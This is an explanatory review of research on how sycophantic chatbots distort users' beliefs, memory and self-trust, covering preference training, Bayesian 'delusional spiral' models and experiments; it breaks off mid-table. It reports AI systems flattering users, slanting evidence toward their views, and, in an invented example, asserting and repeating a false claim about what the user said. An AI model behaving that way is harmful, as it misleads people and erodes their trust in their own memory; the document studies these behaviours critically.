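# Epistemic harms from language models: how chatbots can distort users' beliefs, memory and self-trust

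## What is an epistemic harm, and how could a chatbot cause one?

An epistemic harm is damage to a person's beliefs, to their confidence in those beliefs, to their memory, or to their ability to find and correct their own errors. Propaganda and bad teachers can cause it, and chatbots may be a newer cause. A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it converse about nearly anything. People ask chatbots about legal questions, medical symptoms and private troubles. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at a billion, so even a rare harm could reach many people.

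In an invented case, a woman called Dana writes to a chatbot after a family lunch. Her brother came an hour late, she shouted at him in front of their mother, and she wonders whether she went too far. The chatbot replies that she plainly cares a great deal about her family and that anyone with her standards would have snapped. After some more messages, she asks whether to ring him, and the reply begins, "Since he shouted first, as you told me, the apology should come from him." Dana never wrote that he shouted first, but when she questions it, the chatbot repeats that she mentioned it at the start.

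This conversation could damage Dana's beliefs, her memory or her self-trust. She may now be wrongly sure that she has nothing to apologise for in the quarrel. Her memory may change, so that next week she recalls her brother shouting first. Psychologists call this a false memory, a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently. Or she may remember the lunch correctly but stop relying on her memory, because she thinks the chatbot has the transcript and she has only an impression. That would damage her self-trust, which is her reliance on her own perception, memory and reasoning. When one person does this to another on purpose, it is popularly called gaslighting.

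The chatbot's opening reply is an example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. In ordinary English a sycophant has a motive, but research on chatbots mostly looks only at the pattern in the replies, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*. The simplest kind is factual, as when a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, distinguish this from social sycophancy, which is unwarranted approval of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A reply can be socially sycophantic even if it contradicts the user, for example if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you".

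The later reply, about who shouted first, is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) distinguishes hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, from sycophancy, which biases the selection of what the user sees. A sycophantic reply can therefore consist entirely of true sentences. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates this with two conversations about intermittent fasting. A user who hints that the science is solid gets the studies that found benefits, while a user who hints that fasting is a fad gets the studies that found no advantage over ordinary dieting.

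Slanted selection of this kind does much of its damage to confidence. Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right: of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% turn out true. The standard account of how confidence ought to move is Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the new evidence. Suppose Dana starts at even odds that she was in the right. She has a frank friend who takes people's side 80% of the time when they are in the right and 20% of the time when they are not. The chatbot takes their side 90% of the time either way. If each of them takes her side, her new probability should be:

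Friend: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Chatbot: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.50

The friend's support should make Dana thirty percentage points more confident that she was right, but the chatbot's support should not change her confidence, because it would have supported her just as often if she had been wrong. If she gives the chatbot's reply the same weight as the friend's, she becomes thirty points more confident because of a reply that gave her no information about the quarrel.

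### How training on people's preferences can favour agreement

No developer has to want a sycophantic chatbot in order to end up with one. The usual explanation runs through preference training, which means adjusting a model so that it gives the kind of replies that people, or a scoring model, rate highly. In outline:

1. The developer trains a language model on a large body of text, and then on examples of good replies.
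2. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and a person marks the one they like better.
3. The developer fits a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to many thousands of these choices. It gives every reply a score, and the gap between two scores predicts which reply a person would pick.
4. The chatbot writes replies to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

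Companies now use other signals too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the replies among them. Step 2 is the weak point because raters can reward only what looks good to them. If a rater shares the user's misconception, or just likes a supportive tone, the rater will prefer the reply that agrees with the user, and step 3 turns that preference into a score.

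Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a set of human comparisons released by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, then tested which features predicted the reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to choose truthful replies.

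The results look worse in their test on 266 common misconceptions, where the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts, so the figures show that a preference model can favour sycophancy but are weak evidence of how often it does. Sharma and colleagues also found some sycophancy before the reinforcement stage, and some kinds of it fell as they optimised harder. They therefore concluded only that human preferences probably drive sycophancy in part.

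They did not explain how a mild bias towards agreement in the raters becomes a strong one in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. In the idealised case, training multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer optimises, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Sycophancy rises when agreeing replies are over-represented among high-scoring replies.

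Suppose raters prefer agreement in 55 of 100 comparisons, and the model agrees half the time before this step. The gap in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The trained model agrees 55% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 10, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

To test whether real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they picked the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. On this evidence, the same procedure can also teach a chatbot to correct people, and does so more often than not.

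A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later for that reason. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model before release had liked it.

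Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, and they sorted three preference datasets by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Overall, the reply raters preferred was more validating than the rejected one only slightly more often than it was less validating. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Much of the preference for validation occurred where validation was appropriate. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for social sycophancy, reports a similar pattern for requests for personal advice. Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

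A small average tilt towards validation can still matter, because training amplifies any tilt on the prompts where the user is wrong. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a margin of 23.4 points in favour of validation in one dataset and 2.3 points against it in another, so a developer's choice of training data may matter a good deal. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

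They also found other causes of inappropriate agreement. Developers increasingly have a language model grade replies against a written rubric, and when the researchers had a model write a rubric for "supportiveness", the rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views". A small model trained on rubrics like this one agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on rubrics favouring the opposite values. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question, with no further training, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models.

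Cheng and Reshidi's mathematical model shows that a company can have an incentive to make its chatbot agree with users even when agreement itself isn't rewarded. In the model, the company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised on a topic where it is weaker, and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Because checks can expose the weakness, the company does best by shifting some answers toward what the user already thinks, provided that checking rises steeply enough with surprise. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company does best by exaggerating instead. This is a theorem about an idealised company, but it suggests that repairing the preference data might not remove every incentive to agree.

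### A test for harm

A conversation has harmed someone epistemically if it leaves them further from the truth than they would otherwise have been, more or less confident than the evidence warrants, or less able to notice and correct their mistakes. Dana has been harmed in the first way if the conversation led her to believe, wrongly, that her brother shouted first. She has been harmed in the second way if she was in the right but is now surer of it than a flattering reply can justify.

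The first condition follows *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which counts inaccurate beliefs about reality as one way a chatbot can disempower its user. In its example, a person deciding whether to support a development project comes to think that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. That person may reason well and act on their own values, and still choose badly. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, could see transcripts but seldom what users went on to believe, so they rated "reality distortion potential", meaning how far a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs. A high rating is a warning sign but doesn't show that the harm occurred.

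Several things that resemble harm do not meet the test by themselves:

- Changing someone's mind. If the chatbot had persuaded Dana that she owed an apology, and she did, she would have ended nearer the truth. Sharma, McCain and colleagues likewise separate disempowerment from mere change in behaviour, and from deference, which adults sometimes choose sensibly.
- Being wrong once. A false sentence does nothing to a reader who disbelieves it, or who sees it corrected two messages later. A well-calibrated person who is 90% sure will also be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss cannot show that their confidence was misplaced. If the error sticks, there is a harm, though often a trivial one.
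- Losing an unneeded skill. Few people can still navigate by the stars, and with satellite navigation they know where they are better than their ancestors did. The loss matters when the skill is one that people use to find their own errors. *Who's in Charge?* draws the line there, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the corresponding worry, that leaning on AI for intellectual work may weaken critical thinking itself.

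Sycophancy alone does not meet the test either. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, asked which way they were leaning, and let some of them consult a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned opposite ways, those who could consult it ended up closer together than those who decided alone. Their accuracy on questions with a right answer also improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so the slanted advice still contained useful information.

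Whether a sycophantic chatbot appears harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic reply with a non-sycophantic one, and found that the sycophantic reply left people more convinced that they were in the right in a quarrel. Both results can be true, because a sycophantic chatbot may be better than no chatbot and still worse than a non-sycophantic one.

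### When comfort is what the person wanted

Dana might object to calling this damage. She had a miserable lunch, wanted some kindness, and got it.

Much of the objection is right and is consistent with the test, because comfort need not involve a false belief. A reply can acknowledge that the lunch sounds awful and add that the shouting probably upset her mother. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition of sycophancy that excludes politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy, as long as they do not displace independent judgment or needed correction. *FIGS* (2026), a method for measuring sycophancy over several turns, scores sycophancy and appropriate validation separately. In its experiments, replies written to be as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT's checks for sycophancy, but most failed the FIGS check for appropriate validation. There is also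 some evidence that warmth itself does not affect users' judgment of their own conduct. In an experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply independently of whether it endorsed the user's conduct. Endorsement changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, but warmth had no detectable effect.

The harder case is a person who wants the false part of the reply, and people often do seem to like it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies trusted the sycophantic replies more and preferred them, and in *Who's in Charge?* the conversations rated as moderately or severely risky got more thumbs-up than the baseline. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an even more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. Approval is also poor evidence of harmlessness when the person can't see the harm. Dana thinks the reply is true,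 so she can't weigh its falsehood against the comfort it gives her. She may also want other things, such as being on speaking terms with her brother. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) points out that misinformed users may act against their own goals, in which case correcting them serves what they want. Some harms may also appear too late for a rating at the end of a chat to capture, such as the one described in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). If Dana discounts the reply because she knows the chatbot flatters everyone, her beliefs don't change and the test finds no harm.

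Philosophers make a stronger version of the objection by calling some false beliefs epistemically innocent, meaning that they bring a person real benefits as a thinker that no less irrational belief could bring. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) applies the idea to lonely or distressed users who believe that a chatbot is conscious and understands them. Taking the belief away might remove a source of support without replacing it. The paper also warns that such beliefs can make it harder for a person to tell what is real, and that the harms of delusions may vastly outweigh the benefits. If the benefits do sometimes outweigh the harms, that is a reason to correct the belief gently, but the belief is still false and the person is still less likely to discover this.

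### What researchers still dispute

Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They agreed much less about what counts as sycophancy. Most included giving way to a user's stated position and praising the user without cause, but they were divided over softened feedback and a comforting tone. Benchmark results also conflict. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, which measures whether a model gives up correct answers when challenged, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

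Another difficulty is that quarrels like Dana's have no authoritative answer to check against. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong. Those verdicts are a reasonable substitute for an outside opinion, but the voters have heard only one side. In such cases, it is easier to defend the claim that a chatbot made Dana too confident than the claim that it gave her a false belief, because a reply she would have received whatever she had done cannot justify more certainty.

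*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a rival view, in which the harm is that people accept a fluent answer without checking it against evidence, whether or not they end up believing something false. On that view, Dana could be worse off even if every reply she received was true. The test used here would count her as harmed only if her confidence went beyond her evidence or she became worse at catching errors, and detecting that decline would mean following her for much longer than one conversation.

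## Can agreement mislead even a perfectly rational person?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that sycophancy can harm even people who reason well. In the earlier calculation about Dana and her frank friend, the chatbot's support did damage only when Dana gave it more weight than it deserved, but the simulated user in this model never makes an error of inference. The researchers had her talk to chatbots with different degrees of sycophancy and counted how often she became almost certain of something false. They call this a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more certain of a false belief that the chatbot keeps validating.

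### One round of the model

The user wants to know which of two things is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose they are safe. Neither she nor the chatbot knows this, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices a view, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she speaks up for safety seven times in ten and voices a doubt the other three.
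2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Chandra and colleagues compare them to the day's headlines, one about a study of vaccines and autism and one about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact points towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, which means choosing whatever report will most raise the user's confidence in the view she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
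4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from there.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the share of replies that the chatbot selects to please the user. The chatbot is impartial when π = 0 and always sycophantic when π = 1. It isn't trying to convince the user of any particular view, and if she changes her mind, it will validate the new view just as readily.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the false view reached 99% at any point. They chose this high threshold to represent the certainty at which a person might act on the view, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

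They tested two kinds of user and two kinds of chatbot. The naive user takes every reply to be impartial. The informed user knows exactly how sycophantic replies work but not how often they occur (π), so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and updates her estimate as she goes along. One chatbot may invent a fact when neither of the two true facts it drew suits the user, while the other can only choose between the two it drew.

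### What the simulations found

| | Chatbot that may invent facts | Chatbot that reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | False certainty rises with π, is already above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1, and reaches one half at π = 1 | Lower overall, but it still rises with π and is above the baseline at π = 0.1 |
| Informed user | Much lower; above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from about 0.6 | Also low, but it rises with π and is above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

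The figure is one half because, at π = 1, an inventing chatbot passes on nothing about the world, and the naive user hears only her own opinions repeated with invented headlines to support them. Truth and falsehood are then symmetrical, and nearly everyone becomes certain of one or the other. The early rounds strongly affect which one. It follows from the model's numbers that a user whose first remark happens to favour the falsehood ends up certain of it about 74% of the time.

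Fabrication alone could have caused some of this, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that fabricates just as often but at random, regardless of what the user said. It also misled the naive user, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, random fabrication amounts to a coin toss each round, which would take roughly 23% of users past the threshold within 100 rounds, compared with 50% under sycophancy. Sycophancy misleads more often because a reply that supports the false view makes the user more likely to voice that view in the next round, and so to get another reply supporting it.

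### Where a truthful chatbot tips the user over

A chatbot restricted to true statements can also do this, which is more surprising because the user hears 100 true facts over 100 rounds, and most facts favour the truth. The paper gives simulations rather than odds, but its numbers are simple enough to work out the odds by hand. The calculations in this part are not from the paper.

A fact that points towards safety is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous. The naive user therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each fact on one side and divides by 1.5 for each fact on the other. Starting from even odds:

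Lead of 11 facts: 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 to 1, or 98.9%

Lead of 12 facts: 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, or 99.2%

So she becomes more than 99% sure of the falsehood once she has seen 12 more facts supporting it than supporting the truth. For a user who began 90% sure of the truth, the difference would have to be 17.

This hardly ever happens with an impartial chatbot. The chance that the falsehood ever gets 12 facts ahead, however long she talks, is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%, which is close to the 1% error rate expected at 99% certainty.

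Now take a chatbot that tells only truths but is sycophantic in every reply, and let p be the naive user's belief in the truth. Both facts point to the truth with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and then the chatbot has to report one of them. Both point away with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the remaining 0.48 of cases it has one of each and reports the one that matches the view she voiced, which is the true view with probability p. This gives:

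Chance that the next fact points to the truth = 0.36 + 0.48p

If a user gives the truth a probability of p = 0.5, the chatbot's next fact has a 0.60 chance of pointing toward it. An impartial chatbot would give the same chance, so on average the first reply is no more misleading than an honest one. At p = 0.9 the chance is 0.79, and a user who is already right learns faster than she would from an impartial source. At p = 0.1 it is 0.41. When p is below about 0.29, the next fact is more likely to point away from the truth, and each such fact lowers p further. Three misleading facts at the start lower a user's p from 0.5 to 0.23, and this happens to about one user in eleven.

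Falling below 0.29 doesn't doom her, because a run of good luck can bring her back. The same arithmetic gives the share of naive users who eventually reach 99% certainty in the falsehood, if nothing limits the number of rounds:

| Chatbot | π | Belief in the truth below which the user drifts towards the falsehood | Users who eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0 | None | 0.8% |
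| Truthful | 0.5 | 8% | 6% |
| Truthful | 1 | 29% | 15% |
| Inventing | 0.5 | 40% | 31% |
| Inventing | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A limit of 100 rounds lowers some of these figures a little. A tipping point can exist only if π is above about 0.42 for a truthful chatbot, or about 0.17 for one that invents facts. Below those values, the facts always favour the truth on average, and sycophancy only makes an unlucky run more likely.

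Chandra and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50–70% for π in real chatbots, based on a benchmark that measures how often models shift towards a user's position. This is probably too high. Batista and Griffiths cite the same benchmark for an overall rate of 58.2% on medical and mathematical questions, but report that models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that 62% of a chatbot's arguments supported the user's side gives another estimate. If users are right as often as wrong, a truthful chatbot in the model would produce that share at a π of about 0.5, which is the second row of the table. This estimate treats each consideration in a conversation as an independent fact, which is a doubtful assumption.

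Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, derive a tipping point using different mathematics. They treat belief as a quantity that changes continuously and give the user a natural pull back towards uncertainty. A feedback gain opposes this pull. It equals the strength of the chatbot's echo multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. Below a critical gain, the user returns to uncertainty. Above it, uncertainty is unstable, and a small nudge sends the user towards one conviction or the other. If the pull has strength 0.5 in each direction, the critical gain is 1, and at a gain of 2 the user settles at about 90% certainty in one of the two convictions.

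The loop's gain is a product, so it falls to zero if the user is indifferent to flattery. A chatbot that picks true evidence to suit her can still mislead her, because her trust in the sources creates a second loop with the same effect. Ghosh and colleagues agree with the earlier model on this point. They also find that strong, genuine evidence from outside the loop can pull a convinced user back. However, they did not estimate the gains from data, and their simulated user is not an ideal reasoner, because her beliefs drift back to 50–50 when left alone. The work is therefore more informative about feedback than about rationality.

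### When the user knows what the chatbot is doing

One could object that the naive user isn't perfectly rational. She reasons flawlessly, but from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. Anyone who had used a chatbot for a week might realize that it isn't.

The informed user addresses this problem by comparing each reply with what she had just said. If the replies keep siding with her even when her stated view changes, she concludes that π is high and gives them less weight. On average, her estimates of π follow the true value.

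An inventing chatbot misleads the informed user most often at middling values of π. If nearly every reply is sycophantic, she soon notices and stops learning from the chatbot, so she stays near 50% and isn't misled. If few replies are sycophantic, she mostly hears honest evidence. In between, the chatbot is reliable enough that she listens to it, but it sometimes misleads her. A truthful chatbot produces no such peak, and it misled the informed user more often than the inventing one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications. So restricting a chatbot to true statements protects the naive user, but it may make the slant harder for a suspicious user to spot.

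A rational person who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with her can still be misled by its agreement. Chandra and colleagues compare her situation to Bayesian persuasion in economics, in which a prosecutor raises a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Without evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor then orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this and reasons correctly that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent.

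The judge acts at 50%, however, while the model's threshold is 99%, so a rational person can be misled much less often. Under Bayes' rule, a person who starts from even odds and has correct assumptions about her source will reach 99% certainty in a falsehood at most one time in 99, averaged over the kinds of source she considered possible. The informed user meets those conditions, so her rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over all values of π, cannot exceed about 1%, although it can be higher or lower at particular values.

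A rational person who wrongly trusts the chatbot can be led to false certainty up to half the time, while one who knows exactly how it picks its replies faces a small added risk. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining increases are small, but point to the number of people who use these systems. The difference between the two users is also a reason to warn people about sycophancy, though no real warning could teach anyone exactly how a chatbot picks its replies.

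Conlon and Schwardmann built a model with a more hopeful result, in which a known slant does no harm on average. Suppose two people are deciding how much of their savings to put into shares. One leans towards 70% and the other towards 30%. The chatbot's honest estimate is 50%, but it shifts its answer ten points towards each person's view, telling the first 60% and the second 40%. Both expect a ten-point shift, so they correct for it and read the advice as 50%. If they weigh the advice and their own view equally, they end up at 60% and 40%, just as they would have with an honest adviser.

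If they took the advice at face value, they would end up at 65% and 35%, still closer together than they began. They would move further apart only if the chatbot shaded its advice by more than 20 points (half the distance between their starting views) beyond what they expected. It would then be recommending more than 70% to someone who had only leaned towards 70%.

The two models differ partly because they measure different things. Conlon and Schwardmann look at the average decision after one message, whereas Chandra and colleagues count rare disasters over many rounds. A person can discount a slant correctly on average and still be badly wrong after an unlucky conversation.

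### Evidence made to fit the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths gave a second argument in the same month, February 2026, that assumes a less extreme chatbot. Their chatbot produces examples of what the world would look like if the user were right, rather than searching for the most flattering thing to report.

The user holds several hypotheses and tells the chatbot one of them, choosing each with the probability she assigns to it. A sycophantic chatbot then gives her an example drawn from what that hypothesis predicts, whereas an unbiased one would draw it from the world regardless of what she said. She treats the example as independent evidence and updates her beliefs. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses users might voice and the examples they might get, the exchange leaves the probability users assign to each hypothesis unchanged.

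Suppose, for example, that a bag of marbles is either 80% red or 80% blue, and 100 people think the two equally likely. The bag is actually mostly red. If each person sees their own honest draw, 80 see a red marble and become 80% sure that the bag is mostly red, while 20 see a blue marble and drop to 20%. Their average belief in the truth rises from 50% to 68%.

With the sycophantic chatbot, 50 people say "red" and are each shown a marble from an imaginary red bag, so 40 see red and 10 see blue. The other 50 say "blue", and 40 of them see blue and 10 see red. Altogether, 50 people have seen red and 50 have seen blue. Each person is now 80% sure that the bag matches the marble they saw, but their average belief in the truth is still 50%, because neither their guesses nor the draws depended on the actual bag.

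If the exchanges continue, each person approaches certainty, and about half become certain of the wrong bag. In general, the share who become certain of the truth equals the probability they gave it at the start. A user can't detect the problem from the replies, because on average each kind of example appears exactly as often as her own beliefs predict. She would have to find out where the examples came from.

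### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on people. They adapted a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which the player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. People tend to guess something narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two", and then test it with 8-10-12, which fits. Wason's actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so tests like these kept succeeding and the player didn't learn from them that the guess was too narrow.

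In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and assigned each to one of five versions of the chatbot. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct.

| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence, first to third round |
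|---|---|---|
| Random even-number sequences, regardless of the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Told to praise and validate the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% | Not given here |
| Sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and became somewhat more confident even though about 94% of them were wrong. Every sequence that fitted a guess also satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot misled people by giving them a slanted selection of examples rather than false ones. People who used the version that Batista and Griffiths told to flatter them did no worse than those who used the default. That fits the idea that the choice of examples matters more than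 praise, although the researchers did not report a test of that comparison.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than the headline result. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that sequences fitting the guess would lead to fewer discoveries than sequences contradicting it, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The largest contrast, between default and random, was highly significant but exploratory, meaning they had not committed to that comparison in advance.

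They also say that the default chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to confirm. The differences in discovery and confidence were not significant, and a separate equivalence test supported their claim. For discovery, though, that test treated any gap below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. The rates were only 5.9% and 8.4%, so even a doubling would have fallen within that margin.

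More people also dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sequences that fit their guess. People who found the random sequences baffling may have given up, which makes the average fall in confidence of 56.8 points hard to trust. Dropout probably does not explain the difference in how many people discovered the rule. Even if everyone missing had failed to find it, the discovery rate in the random condition would have been about 25%, still four times the default rate.

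The experiment had only three rounds, and the first always used 2-4-6, so each participant saw just two sequences supplied by the chatbot. That is too few to show the long rise in certainty that the mathematics predicts. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well. Looking for confirming cases is often a sensible strategy, as Batista and Griffiths note, and it misleads people most when their guess is a narrower version of the truth, as "even numbers that go up by two" is here. Participants also had nothing at stake, and beliefs about politics or one's family may be harder or easier to shift.

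### From ideal users to real ones

The models provide a counterexample, which is enough to show that a delusional spiral does not require irrationality. Chandra and colleagues conclude that nobody should blame these spirals on lazy or fallacious thinking by the user. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the models don't show whether people who have spiralled in real life did so in this way or because of wishful thinking, illness or something else.

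The models also don't measure how often real users behave this way. Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrary but plausible-seeming values for the starting belief, the strength of the facts and the length of the conversation. They report that other choices change all the rates but not the pattern across conditions. A user who begins nearly sure of the truth is much safer than one who begins at 50%, and most people who ask about vaccines or the shape of the earth do not begin at 50%. Multiplying a percentage from the simulations by the number of ChatGPT users would therefore not give a valid estimate of how many of them behave this way.

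Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how robust people can be, which seems too strong. The bound holds for someone who has the same information and is trying to learn from the chatbot. But a stubborn person who ignores every reply will never spiral, and so will do better than the naive user while reasoning worse. Real people also lose interest, stop for the night and ask family members, while the simulated user has no other source of information and never checks anything.

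Checking might help less if people mostly check what surprises them, as in Cheng and Reshidi's model. They show that this habit can be rational, for instance if others will blame the user only for errors that made her depart from the status quo. She then gives the least scrutiny to answers that agree with her, which are the ones that feed a spiral.

The best evidence on whether ordinary users resemble the naive user or the informed one comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and it somewhat favours the informed one. People who leaned opposite ways converged by 0.22 standard deviations. Nearly all of this convergence disappeared when the chatbot was made more sycophantic, but people still did not move apart relative to those who had no chatbot. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery.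 But the conversations concerned matters such as how to split a small sum of money and lasted about three minutes, with four or five replies from the chatbot, so a spiral that takes dozens of rounds would not have had time to start.

There is some evidence from real chat logs that the feedback loop exists in long conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compares two statistical models of conversations involving delusions, one in which user and chatbot influence each other and one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the user. The two-way model fits significantly better. In those logs, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. The sample includes only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

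## What does an agreeable chatbot do to people's judgment in experiments?

Experiments can give a better idea than logs of troubled conversations of what people would have believed without the chatbot, because researchers randomly assign some participants to an agreeable chatbot and others to a comparison group. The results so far depend a good deal on what the comparison group was given.

### Quarrels, imagined and real

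Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. In every case, the voters had blamed this person and GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the person's conduct or agreed with the voters. They then wrote a message to the other party and answered questions as if the dispute were their own.

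In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a live chatbot over eight turns. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a sycophantic chatbot on the same pattern for *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", but not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. It was therefore not supposed to bring up apologising unless the user did.

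Afterwards participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far their behaviour was in the right. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. Compared with non-sycophantic replies, the sycophantic ones had these effects:

| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
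| Written dilemma, with warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Written dilemma, with reply labelled AI or human | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
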